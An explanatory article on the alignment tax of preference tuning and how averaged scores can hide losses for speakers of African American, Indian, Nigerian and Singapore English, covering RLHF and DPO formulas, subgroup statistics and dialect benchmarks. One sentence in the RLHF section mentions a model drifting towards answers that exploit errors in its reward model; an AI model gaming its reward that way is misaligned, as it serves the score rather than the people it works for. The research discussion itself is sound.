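# The alignment tax across English dialects: who gains and who loses from preference tuning

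## What is the alignment tax, and which Englishes are at issue?

The alignment tax is the ability that a language model loses when its developers train it to be helpful, harmless or preferred by the people who judge its answers. Researchers measure it by giving the model the same test before and after that training and subtracting the second score from the first, so a positive number is a loss. A single number for a whole test can hide differences, because a model may keep its skill on one kind of question or wording and lose it on another. The people who use English-language models include speakers of African American, Indian, Nigerian and Singapore English, whose grammar differs from that of standard American English in regular ways. Researchers have started to ask whether these speakers lose more from the training and gain less.

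"Alignment" in this sense covers several stages of training, and the size of the tax depends on which of them one counts.

### From base model to assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that most later work follows. It describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, the forerunners of ChatGPT. The researchers started from GPT-3, a base model, which is a model trained only to predict text. A base model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks. When the researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story prompts, a plausible continuation because a web page might well contain a list of writing exercises. Any training after the base model stage is called post-training.

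Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on roughly 13,000 prompts.

Preference tuning follows, and it replaces written examples with judgements. The contractors saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine answers give 36), and the researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual assumption behind it is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical account of paired comparisons, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

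$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, $r$ the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ so as to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

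$$L_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of human comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it.

The score $r$ depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who judged the answer, so all the judges' choices end up on one common scale. Here the judges were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method fits a model to the preferences of a particular paid group working under particular instructions, and they did not present those preferences as human values in general.

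The last stage in the recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. The objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

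$\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\phi$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the SFT model gave to the same answer. The logarithm of their ratio grows as the new model drifts from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Without that penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that exploit errors in the reward model. The second term, with weight $\gamma$, was a response to the alignment tax. It maintains the model's ability to predict ordinary text of the kind it saw before post-training ($D_{\text{pretrain}}$). Setting $\gamma$ to zero removes this term.

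Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed how in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and the method goes by the initials DPO. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) retraces, starts from the RLHF objective without its last term. The model that maximises this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

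In words: take the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiply the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the sum of two terms: the rise in the answer's log-probability, $\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and $\log Z(x)$. The awkward quantity $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of the losing answer from that of the winner. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a loss that contains no reward model at all:

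$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Now $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the language model itself, and $s_\theta$ measures how much more probable an answer has become since tuning began. The loss still penalizes drift through $\beta$ and the starting model, but it depends only on the gap in $s_\theta$ between the two answers. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the loser less likely without making the winner more likely.

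Since about 2025, many developers have added another kind of post-training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward as coming from a simple deterministic function instead of a model of human taste. The function might check whether an answer matches or whether code runs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, made the approach popular. Although it is distinct from preference tuning, it is part of the same pipeline, so a before-and-after comparison of a finished product includes the effects of both.

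### How the term came into use

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic raised the worry that an aligned model might be weaker than a raw one, and called this possible loss a "tax". They measured it without preference tuning, by comparing test results with and without a long prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of writing Python code, the smaller models did clearly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse. The researchers discussed these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" and warned that a stronger intervention than a prompt might still weaken a model.

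Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered their model's scores, relative to GPT-3, on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and translation from French. They worried partly that people would prefer unaligned models if aligned ones were worse at useful tasks. Raising the drift penalty $\beta$ cut the reward considerably and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores. Mixing in ordinary text through the $\gamma$ term worked better. It raised HellaSwag above its GPT-3 level, although DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed somewhat below theirs. The contractors still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so the trade-off seemed worthwhile, at least to people like them.

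Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, then studied the tax itself. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, with SFT and then RLHF, and tracked its scores during training. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose before they fell, so stopping early would have shown a gain. Among the remedies they compared, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF takes little compute and preserves more of the old abilities at a given reward than nearly all the alternatives, but it does not eliminate the trade-off.

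These three papers measure slightly different things. Ouyang and colleagues compared the finished model with the base model, so their tax includes the effects of SFT. Lin and colleagues used the model after SFT as their starting point. The same model can therefore have a low tax by the second definition and a high one by the first, and much of the confusion over whether the tax is large comes from comparing figures with different starting points.

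### What work from 2026 finds

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, give the definition as a formula, which in simpler notation reads:

$$\text{tax}(Q) = S_{\text{before}}(Q) - S_{\text{after}}(Q)$$

Here $Q$ is a set of test questions, and $S_{\text{before}}$ and $S_{\text{after}}$ are the model's scores on it before and after alignment. A model's alignment tax is defined only for a particular set of questions, in whatever language and style their writers chose.

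Sun and colleagues attribute the alignment tax at least partly to interference, meaning that the parameter changes that make a model safer overlap with those that support its older skills. They list poor data, badly specified objectives, excessive refusals, training settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks as other possible causes. Their remedy uses a small sample of general tasks to estimate which directions of change would do harm, then removes those directions from each update, so it can only protect abilities that the sample covers.

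In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with DPO on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human preference pairs. The model's average over five tests of general ability fell from 76.86 to 71.51, a tax of 5.35 points, while its alignment score rose from 61.64 to 65.40. The alignment score measures only the percentage of unseen pairs for which the model gives the human-preferred answer a higher probability than the other. On a test set of 2,354 pairs, the model agreed with the human judges on about 90 more pairs after tuning.

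The losses behind this average varied widely by task. Scores for following precise instructions fell from 80.55 to 70.68, and those for grade-school mathematics from 84.91 to 76.27, while general knowledge fell only 2.56 points and science questions 2.05. The same training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, lowered the average by 2.31 points, less than half as much, with a similar gain in alignment. Kim and colleagues call their starting points "base" models, but the developers of both had already put them through post-training, so the figures measure the loss from one more round, not from the full process that starts with a model that has had no post-training.

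The alignment tax also depends heavily on which preference pairs are used, and some of it comes from careless data selection. When Kim and colleagues tuned the Llama model on a random 5% of the data, it lost 2.09 points and gained 3.16 in alignment, which was most of the gain from the full data with well under half the loss. When they chose the 5% by their own method, the model lost only 0.86 and gained 4.61. Their method avoids pairs whose two answers differ greatly in length and pairs on which the starting model already has a strong preference, whether or not it matches the judges'.

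Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, showed that the loss can vary widely between tasks within a single model. Yuan tuned Qwen3.5-4B with a variant of DPO that adjusts for answer length and rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer likely, repeating the training with eight random seeds. Yuan then tested the model on three tasks about company filings, with 160 items each. Accuracy at extracting a company's ticker, a section and a date went from 97.50% to 96.95%, which is not a meaningful change. Accuracy at writing a structured command in JSON fell 3.52 points. Accuracy at sorting a query under one of five fixed labels fell from 93.75% to 63.59%, partly because the model produced labels that matched the required style, all capitals and underscores, but were not among the five.

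Extraction may have been the task that suffered because it calls for a bare label, while most of Yuan's preference pairs rewarded long analytical prose. Yuan rightly treats this as a hypothesis, since the study covers only three tasks. At least 96% of the gap in the DPO loss came from the rejected answers becoming less likely, which the formula allows, though Yuan did not establish that this caused the damage. The study used one small model, synthetic preferences and a light form of tuning that touches 0.034% of the parameters, so a 30-point loss is not a figure to expect elsewhere. The warning about averages does carry over, as does a warning about scoring. Midway through training, extraction scored about 62% when an exact match was required but about 99% when "1" was accepted for "Item 1", so strict scoring can make a change in wording look like a lost ability.

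Ordinary benchmarks can also miss a loss. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models predicted what real people did in games such as bargaining and persuasion. In games of several rounds, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games, the aligned model predicted better about four times as often as the base model. Shapira and colleagues interpret this as a shift from how people behave towards how people think one ought to behave. If they are right, the usual tests of knowledge and mathematics would not detect the shift, because those tests don't involve predicting people.

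In the 2026 results, the alignment tax averages a few points for models of this size, but it is much larger on some tasks and absent on others. These models are small by current standards, so the losses may differ in size in the largest commercial systems.

### The Englishes

Standard American English (SAE) is the variety used in American schoolbooks and newspapers, and most studies use it as the reference. The other varieties here have grammars too. Of these, computational researchers have described African American English (AAE) most fully. In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) estimate that it has nearly 33 million speakers, about 80% of African Americans, based on a figure from 1997. The table gives a few well-known features of each variety, though individual speakers vary in how many they use.

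| Variety | Some grammatical features | Example | SAE equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | *Is* and *are* can drop; two negatives can mark a single negation; present-tense verbs need no *-s* | He don't have no camera. | He doesn't have a camera. |
| Indian English | *-ing* forms with verbs such as *have* and *know*; one fixed tag for all questions; *only* after a word for emphasis | She is having two brothers, isn't it? | She has two brothers, doesn't she? |
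| Nigerian English | Plurals of nouns such as *equipment*; prepositions after verbs such as *request*; no *to* after *enable* | They requested for new equipments to enable us finish the work. | They requested new equipment to enable us to finish the work. |
| Singapore English (colloquial) | *Already* marks a completed action; verbs need no ending; particles such as *lah* show the speaker's attitude | My sister eat already lah. | My sister has already eaten. |

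These features follow rules and are not mistakes in standard English. An AAE speaker can drop *is* roughly where an SAE speaker could shorten it to *'s*, so "She at home" is grammatical and "I don't know where she" is not. Some forms mark distinctions that SAE makes only with extra words. For example, "He been ate" means that he ate a long time ago. Ziems and colleagues wrote AAE rules into a computer program and asked AAE speakers in Atlanta whether the resulting sentences made sense. For each rule they checked, a majority of the three judges accepted between 91% and 98% of the changes. The judges disagreed mostly about whether someone would say such a thing in a given social setting, and much less about grammar.

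Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin are different enough that a model's performance in one is poor evidence of its performance in the other. Nigerian English is the variety of English used in the country's schools and courts. Nigerian Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English but has its own grammar, and linguists generally treat it as a distinct language. For example, "I have eaten" is "I don chop" in Pidgin, which an English speaker from elsewhere would probably not understand.

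People also switch between varieties. A Nigerian office worker may write to a manager in near-textbook English, to a colleague in English with local features, and to a friend in Pidgin. Many AAE speakers switch to SAE at work, and the Twitter data from which Ziems and colleagues drew AAE vocabulary contained such switching. An experiment that feeds a model AAE sentences therefore measures how the model handles AAE text, and its results apply to AAE speakers only when they write in AAE. However, having to switch to get a good answer is also a disadvantage.

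Names vary across papers. AAE is also called African American Vernacular English (AAVE), the term in *VALUE*, and African American Language. Some researchers call SAE "White Mainstream English" to make the point that it too belongs to particular people. Colloquial Singapore English is better known as Singlish. "Nonstandard" means only that a text departs from the reference variety. The word is awkward for Indian, Nigerian and Singapore English because they have educated standards of their own.

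Ziems and colleagues observed that GLUE and SuperGLUE, for years the main tests of English language understanding, contain only textbook SAE. The tests used to measure the alignment tax are similarly limited. SQuAD and DROP use passages from Wikipedia, and the knowledge, science and mathematics tests in the 2026 work read like school examinations. Ouyang and colleagues reported that over 96% of their training data was English, but that figure doesn't distinguish between varieties of English. Almost all of the published losses come from questions in standard English, so they show little about how much the same training helps or harms people who write in other varieties.

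## How can an overall gain hide a loss for one group of speakers?

When a test includes questions in several varieties of English, the overall score can rise while the score on one variety falls, so the overall score alone doesn't show which speakers bear the alignment tax. Finding out whether this has happened requires the model's scores on both standard and dialect input, each measured before and after the training.

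### Lower level, smaller gain, regression

Let $S_{s0}$ and $S_{s1}$ be the scores on standard input before and after training, and $S_{d0}$ and $S_{d1}$ the scores on dialect input. The change for each is

$$\Delta_s = S_{s1} - S_{s0} \qquad\qquad \Delta_d = S_{d1} - S_{d0}$$

Dialect speakers have a lower level if the finished model scores worse on their input, $S_{d1} < S_{s1}$. They have a smaller gain if both scores rise but theirs rises less, $0 < \Delta_d < \Delta_s$. They have a regression if their score falls, $\Delta_d < 0$, regardless of how other groups' scores change.

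The dialect gap is the standard score minus the dialect score for one model at one stage. The change in gap is a difference of differences:

$$C = (S_{s1} - S_{d1}) - (S_{s0} - S_{d0}) = \Delta_s - \Delta_d$$

$C$ is also the alignment tax on dialect input minus the alignment tax on standard input. If $C$ is 5, training lowered scores on dialect input by five points more than on standard input, or raised them by five points less.

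The scores in this table are invented.

| Outcome for dialect speakers | Standard score | Dialect score | Dialect gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level, but a larger gain | 70 → 80 | 60 → 72 | 10 → 8 | −2 |
| Smaller gain | 70 → 80 | 68 → 72 | 2 → 8 | +6 |
| Regression while the standard score rises | 78 → 80 | 74 → 72 | 4 → 8 | +4 |
| Regression while the standard score also falls | 84 → 80 | 75 → 72 | 9 → 8 | −1 |

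All four finished models score 80 on standard input and 72 on dialect input, so testing only the finished models can't show whether training caused the eight-point gap. The change in the gap also doesn't show whether training left dialect speakers better or worse off. The gap widened most in a row where they gained four points, and it narrowed in the last row, where they lost three.

### How weights hide a loss

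An overall score is an average over questions, so each group of questions counts in proportion to its size. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the test, and the questions stay the same before and after training, then

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \sum_g w_g\,\Delta_g$$

Take an invented test with 95% of its questions in SAE, 3% in AAE and 2% in Nigerian English. Training raises the SAE score by 4 points, lowers the AAE score by 6 and lowers the Nigerian English score by 10. The overall change is

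$$0.95 \times 4 + 0.03 \times (-6) + 0.02 \times (-10) = 3.80 - 0.18 - 0.20 = 3.42$$

A developer could truthfully announce an improvement of 3.42 points. If all three groups had gained 4 points, the improvement would have been 4.00, so the two serious regressions lower it by only 0.58 points. On a test of 1,000 questions with scores near 70%, the standard error of the score is about 1.4 points, so nobody would notice a difference that small. The two smaller groups would have to lose 76 points on average to cancel the overall gain.

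If each group gets equal weight, the same results average to a loss of 4 points. Neither average is more correct than the other. Weighting by share gives the expected change for a question drawn at random from the test, while equal weighting gives it for a variety drawn at random from the list. A reader can't work out the three separate changes from either average.

Dialect speakers have a larger share in that example than in the data that developers use for preference tuning. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote programs to detect certain grammatical features of AAE and Singapore English in the published preference data of two open models. They found at least one such feature in 0.81% of the prompts for OLMo-2-7B and 0.64% for Tülu-3-8B. Suppose that accuracy on these prompts is four points lower than on the rest, roughly the drop researchers have found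 when reward models judge AAE. At a share of 0.81%, this lowers overall accuracy by $0.0081 \times 4 \approx 0.03$ points. In a test of 2,354 preference pairs, the number that Kim and colleagues used, the same share would be about 19 pairs, and the four-point drop would amount to less than one additional error.

Even 0.81% is probably too high for those features. Kou and colleagues ran the programs on 162,842 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and the programs found hits for AAE in 0.50% of them. An expert panel checked 13 of the hits and confirmed three. Most of the false hits were supposed double negatives, and they came mostly from templated writing prompts, computer code and names. The panel confirmed only one in eleven of the supposed double negatives. After correcting for these errors, the researchers estimated the share at about 0.12%,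 with a 95% interval from 0.04% to 0.25%.

The share of all dialect text could also be considerably higher than 0.12%, because that estimate covers only a few features of one variety. Kou and colleagues left out two of the best-known AAE features, the dropped *is* and the verb without *-s*, because their detectors for these flagged up to half of a model's replies to standard English requests. They also didn't search the preference data for Indian or Nigerian English.

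One in 800 is also a share of messages, not of people. Ziems and colleagues estimate that AAE speakers make up about a tenth of the US population, and many of them switch to SAE in some settings. A loss on one message in 800 could therefore affect far more than one user in 800, with each encountering it only occasionally.

### The choice of scale

Suppose that training raises one group's score from 80 to 90 and another's from 60 to 72. Who gained more?

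| Measure | 80 → 90 | 60 → 72 | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 10 | 12 | The group that began at 60 |
| Gain as a share of the old score | 12.5% | 20% | The group that began at 60 |
| Share of errors removed | 50% | 30% | The group that began at 80 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.81 | 0.54 | The group that began at 80 |

Statisticians often convert an accuracy $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because this stretches out the ends of the scale, where each further point is harder to gain. The gap narrowed from 20 to 18 points, but it widened when measured as a ratio of errors, because the weaker group used to get twice as many wrong answers as the stronger one and now gets 2.8 times as many.

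Points seem the better measure of how many more questions the model now answers correctly for each group. Errors seem better for showing how much more often the model fails one user than another. I doubt any general argument could settle the choice, so researchers have good reason to publish all four raw scores and let readers convert them.

However, the choice of scale affects only comparisons between gains. Every scale that rises with accuracy shows a fall in accuracy as a fall and ranks any two scores in the same order. A regression is therefore a more robust finding than a smaller gain, because converting points into errors cannot remove it. If the standard score rises while the dialect score falls, the gap has moved against dialect speakers on every such scale.

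### Floors and ceilings

A test can also be too hard or too easy to show a difference between groups. On a very hard test, every group scores near zero, or near chance if the questions are multiple choice, so the groups look equal. This is called a floor effect. On a very easy test, every group scores near 100, which is called a ceiling effect.

The best-known comparison of how models handle different Englishes before and after tuning is *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024). It used transcripts of a word game played by pairs of speakers from the United States, India and Nigeria. One player gives hints about a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the other guesses. The researchers cut each transcript just before the correct guess and asked a model for the word. The base model, Mistral 7B, got only about 8% right in every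 variety. After SFT, its score rose by 29.3 points on the American games, 20.3 on the Nigerian and 15.2 on the Indian.

Indian speakers got a much better model than they had before, but they gained less than American speakers, so the gap between American and Indian English grew by 14.1 points. The choice of scale doesn't change the order of the groups, because all three started at about the same level. SFT removed roughly 32% of the errors on American games and 17% on Indian ones.

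It is unclear whether training created the inequality or revealed it. Mistral may already have understood American players better but been unable to show this until SFT taught it the task, or the SFT examples may have favoured American English. The base model's score of 8% is compatible with both explanations, because a model that mostly fails to play the game will fail in all three varieties, however well it understands each of them. The games also differed between countries, so some of the final gap may come from harder hints. Indian users of the finished model face the gap whatever its cause, but a developer who wants to fix it needs to know which explanation is right.

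When a model gets almost every question wrong, even the direction of the gap between dialects can be due to chance. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 reasoning questions. The resulting parallel benchmark, ReDial, has each question in both SAE and AAE, with the same meaning and the same correct answer. On the 240 planning questions, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 6 right in SAE (2.5%) and 16 in AAE (6.7%). It would be rash to conclude that the model plans better in AAE, and the advantage vanished when the researchers told it to think step by step (2.9% in SAE and 2.5% in AAE).

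Ceiling effects are a bigger concern with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company introduced harder safety tests because models were nearing the maximum score on its older ones. If a model scores 98 in one variety and 97 in another, it may handle both equally well, or the questions may be too easy to expose the difference. Testing both varieties with harder questions would show which explanation is right.

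### How many questions does it take?

A gap of a few points may be luck. A parallel benchmark helps here, because the model answers every question twice and most of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Questions that it gets right in both versions, or wrong in both, say nothing about the gap. Let $b$ be the number that it gets right only in the standard version and $c$ the number that it gets right only in the dialect version. With $n$ questions, the gap is $(b-c)/n$. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares the split between $b$ and $c$ with the split that a fair coin would give:

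$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If there is no real difference, a value above 3.84 occurs about 5% of the time, and researchers conventionally call such a result significant. When there are few disagreements, they calculate the exact coin-toss probabilities instead.

If a model answers 200 questions in both SAE and AAE, and gets only the SAE version right on 19 and only the AAE version right on 11, the gap is four percentage points. But $\chi^2$ is only 2.1, and a fair coin tossed 30 times would give a split at least this uneven about one time in five. With 730 questions and a split of 69 to 40, the gap is again four points, but $\chi^2$ is 7.7 and a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven less than one time in a hundred.

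The chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size is its power. To have 80% power, a study needs about

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q} + 0.84\sqrt{q-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

pairs, where $\delta$ is the true difference and $q$ is the share of pairs that disagree. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a four-point difference with 15% of pairs disagreeing, the answer is about 730. For a two-point difference it is about 2,900. Without pairs the numbers are worse: if each variety has its own separate questions and the model gets about 70% of them right, a four-point difference takes some 2,060 questions per variety.

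By this formula, ReDial's 1,216 pairs are enough to detect a gap of about three points, but its 240 planning questions can reliably detect only a gap of about seven. Lin, Mao and colleagues found significant gaps for every model except Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose overall scores differed by one or two points. A test of that size could easily miss a real difference so small. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) reran a modified ReDial on later models, including GPT-5.5, with about 300 questions per condition, and found a gap in every model family. With 300 pairs, a single comparison can reliably detect only gaps of six points or more, so the consistent direction of the gaps is better evidence than the size of any one of them.

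McNemar's test also works for a regression. Each pair is then the same dialect question before and after training, where $b$ counts the questions the model got right only before training and $c$ counts those it got right only after. A change in the gap is harder to detect because it requires four answers to each question and includes the noise of two gaps. If the disagreements before and after training fall on unrelated questions, detecting a four-point change takes about 1,470 questions, twice as many as detecting a four-point gap, so a study large enough to show that a gap exists may well be too small to show that training widened it. If the disagreements fall on the same questions both times, part of the noise cancels and fewer questions are needed.

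### What developers publish

OpenAI already breaks down its results in several ways. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the model safety chapter gives results by type of harm and, separately, for users under 18 in six categories, from eating disorders to graphic violence. The health chapter gives scores on four versions of a medical benchmark. Neither chapter gives results by variety of English. The GPT-5.6 card lists a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation" among its bias tests. OpenAI has used "first-person fairness" to mean the fair treatment of a chatbot's own users, as opposed to the people they ask it about.

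OpenAI also has the statistical tool that a dialect comparison would need. Its card for GPT-5.5 Instant compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, in eight categories of harmful content and marks the changes that are significant under an exact McNemar test. The safety score for gore fell from 86.7% to 70.3% and the score for sexual content from 85.7% to 80.6%, and OpenAI marked both falls as significant. It did not mark the fall for hate, from 90.4% to 82.7%, although this was larger than the fall for sexual content. This can happen when a category has fewer test cases, or when the two models disagree on more cases in both directions. It is a fairly good example of why a table of group results needs sample sizes next to the scores.

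Anthropic lists multilingual tasks among the areas in which it tested Claude Opus 5. Such tests generally compare one language with another, so they can count as multilingual even if they treat English as a single entry. Google DeepMind publishes model cards, which it describes as overviews of how each model was designed and evaluated. Its card for Gemini 4 Argon would be a natural place to report results for each variety of English.

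### Should developers report each variety separately?

There is a case for developers to check each group's results separately before release, because if a group supplies 1% of the questions, no one can detect its regression from the total. Users have no practical way of finding the regression themselves, since they see neither the earlier model nor the answers that other people get. Developers have the earlier model, and they can still act on a regression they find before release. They also control most of what could cause the harm. Ryan and colleagues point out that developers choose who gives feedback, which prompts to use and who writes the example answers, whereas a base model's training data is mostly whatever the internet provides.

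Critics can rightly object that splitting an ordinary test by group leaves samples too small to mean anything. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes an audit of a content moderation system that compared error rates by source language. The system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless items whose language was unknown and 4 of 46 harmless English ones. The gap is eight points, but a single item in the smaller group moves its rate by more than that, and the audit had only about an 11% chance of detecting an eight-point gap. *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that scores on small test sets, in a range from 50 to 500 examples, depended heavily on which examples they contained. In a medical setting, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports that statistical power fell sharply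 as the subgroups became more specific, and that the usual p-values were unreliable in the smallest ones.

One response is to borrow strength from other groups. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) recommends empirical Bayes estimates, and *SureMap* (2024) compares other estimators with the plain group average for large and small groups. In its simplest form, an empirical Bayes estimate for a group is

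$$\hat\Delta_g = \lambda_g\,\Delta_g + (1-\lambda_g)\,\bar\Delta \qquad\qquad \lambda_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_g^2}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change across groups, $\tau$ measures how much groups truly differ and $\sigma_g$ is the standard error of the group's own result. The less data a group has, the more its estimate moves towards the average. This makes the estimates more accurate over many groups, and the 2024 study found narrower confidence intervals that still covered the truth about as often as they should. For the present purpose it has an awkward side. Take the Nigerian English speakers of the invented example, who lost 10 points, and suppose that $\sigma_g$ is 8 points, $\tau$ is 4 and the average change is the overall 3.42. Then $\lambda_g$ is 0.2, and the estimate becomes a gain of 0.7 points. With so little data that may be a sensible guess. But it replaces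 a measured loss with an assumption that this group resembles the others, which is the very thing in dispute, so the raw figure should appear beside it.

A better response is to write pairs of test questions, one in AAE and one in standard English, instead of relying on ordinary tests. If 0.12% of messages contain AAE, a developer would have to sample about 600,000 messages to find 730 that do, and those would have no standard versions to compare with. Writing 730 pairs is much less work. Lin, Mao and colleagues produced 1,216 pairs with 13 annotators, although they also had to check that each rewritten question sounded natural and kept its meaning.

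Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. A developer who tests ten varieties on five tasks makes 50 comparisons, and should expect two or three false alarms at the 5% level even if training treats everyone alike. Lin, Mao and colleagues guarded against this with the Holm correction, which orders the results from strongest to weakest and holds the strongest to a limit of 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next to 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With 50 comparisons the first limit is 0.1%, and detecting a four-point gap at that limit takes about 1,600 pairs instead of 730, so the correction also makes real losses easier to miss. Choosing a few main comparisons in advance reduces the problem. Since a developer may have little wish to find a gap, it also seems wiser to publish every estimate with its interval than to publish only those that pass the correction.

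I think the most serious objection is the one about inferring who a user is, at least for any plan that relies on real conversations. The expert panel rejected 10 of the 13 messages that Kou and colleagues' programs had flagged as AAE. Even a perfect detector would identify only how someone writes, so it would miss AAE speakers who write in SAE. It would also amount to guessing people's ethnicity without asking them. OpenAI already applies special protections to users it predicts are under 18, so companies evidently make some inferences of this kind, but a wrong guess about age raises different concerns from a secret guess about race.

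A parallel benchmark avoids this difficulty because a speaker wrote each question and the variety is known from the start. It can measure $\Delta_g$ without anyone's private messages, but not $w_g$, the share of real use that each variety makes up, or how often people use dialect features when they type to a chatbot. To measure those, developers would have to ask volunteers to describe their own English and share some of their conversations.

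## How large are the gaps that dialect benchmarks find?

On ReDial, a parallel benchmark of reasoning questions in SAE and AAE, the dialect gap averaged nearly seven points for models in use in 2024. On a revised version of the same questions in 2026, the gap ranged from about one and a half to six points. There is less evidence for Indian, Singapore and Nigerian English, and much of it comes from computer-generated dialect text. This matters because a model can get a reworded question wrong for reasons that have little to do with dialect.

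### Three ways to build a test

The easiest way to build a dialect benchmark is to use a program to rewrite an existing test. For VALUE, Ziems and colleagues took seven tasks from GLUE and applied rules for 11 features of AAE grammar. They also replaced individual words, such as "sister" with "sista", using a dictionary of 1,988 pairs they had compiled from Twitter. A follow-up, *Multi-VALUE* (2022), extends the method to other varieties, using rules drawn from linguistic research and checked by native speakers. It covers 50 varieties, according to the review of earlier dialect tests in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026).

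Because the program changes only what its rules specify, researchers can add one feature at a time and see which ones cause mistakes. Ziems and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a small language model that predates chatbots, on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Among the pairs that RoBERTa had judged correctly, a double negative caused a new mistake in 6.9% of cases, a dropped *is* or other auxiliary in 4.2%, and a verb without its standard ending in 2.9%. These figures don't count mistakes that the same changes corrected. With all the rules in use, RoBERTa's score fell from 83.6 to 82.8.

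However, VALUE applies its rules wherever it can, regardless of context, whereas a speaker decides how many dialect features to use and when. Ziems and colleagues warn that the resulting text may look exaggerated. A rule that drops the possessive *'s* can also damage a brand name such as Reese's Pieces.

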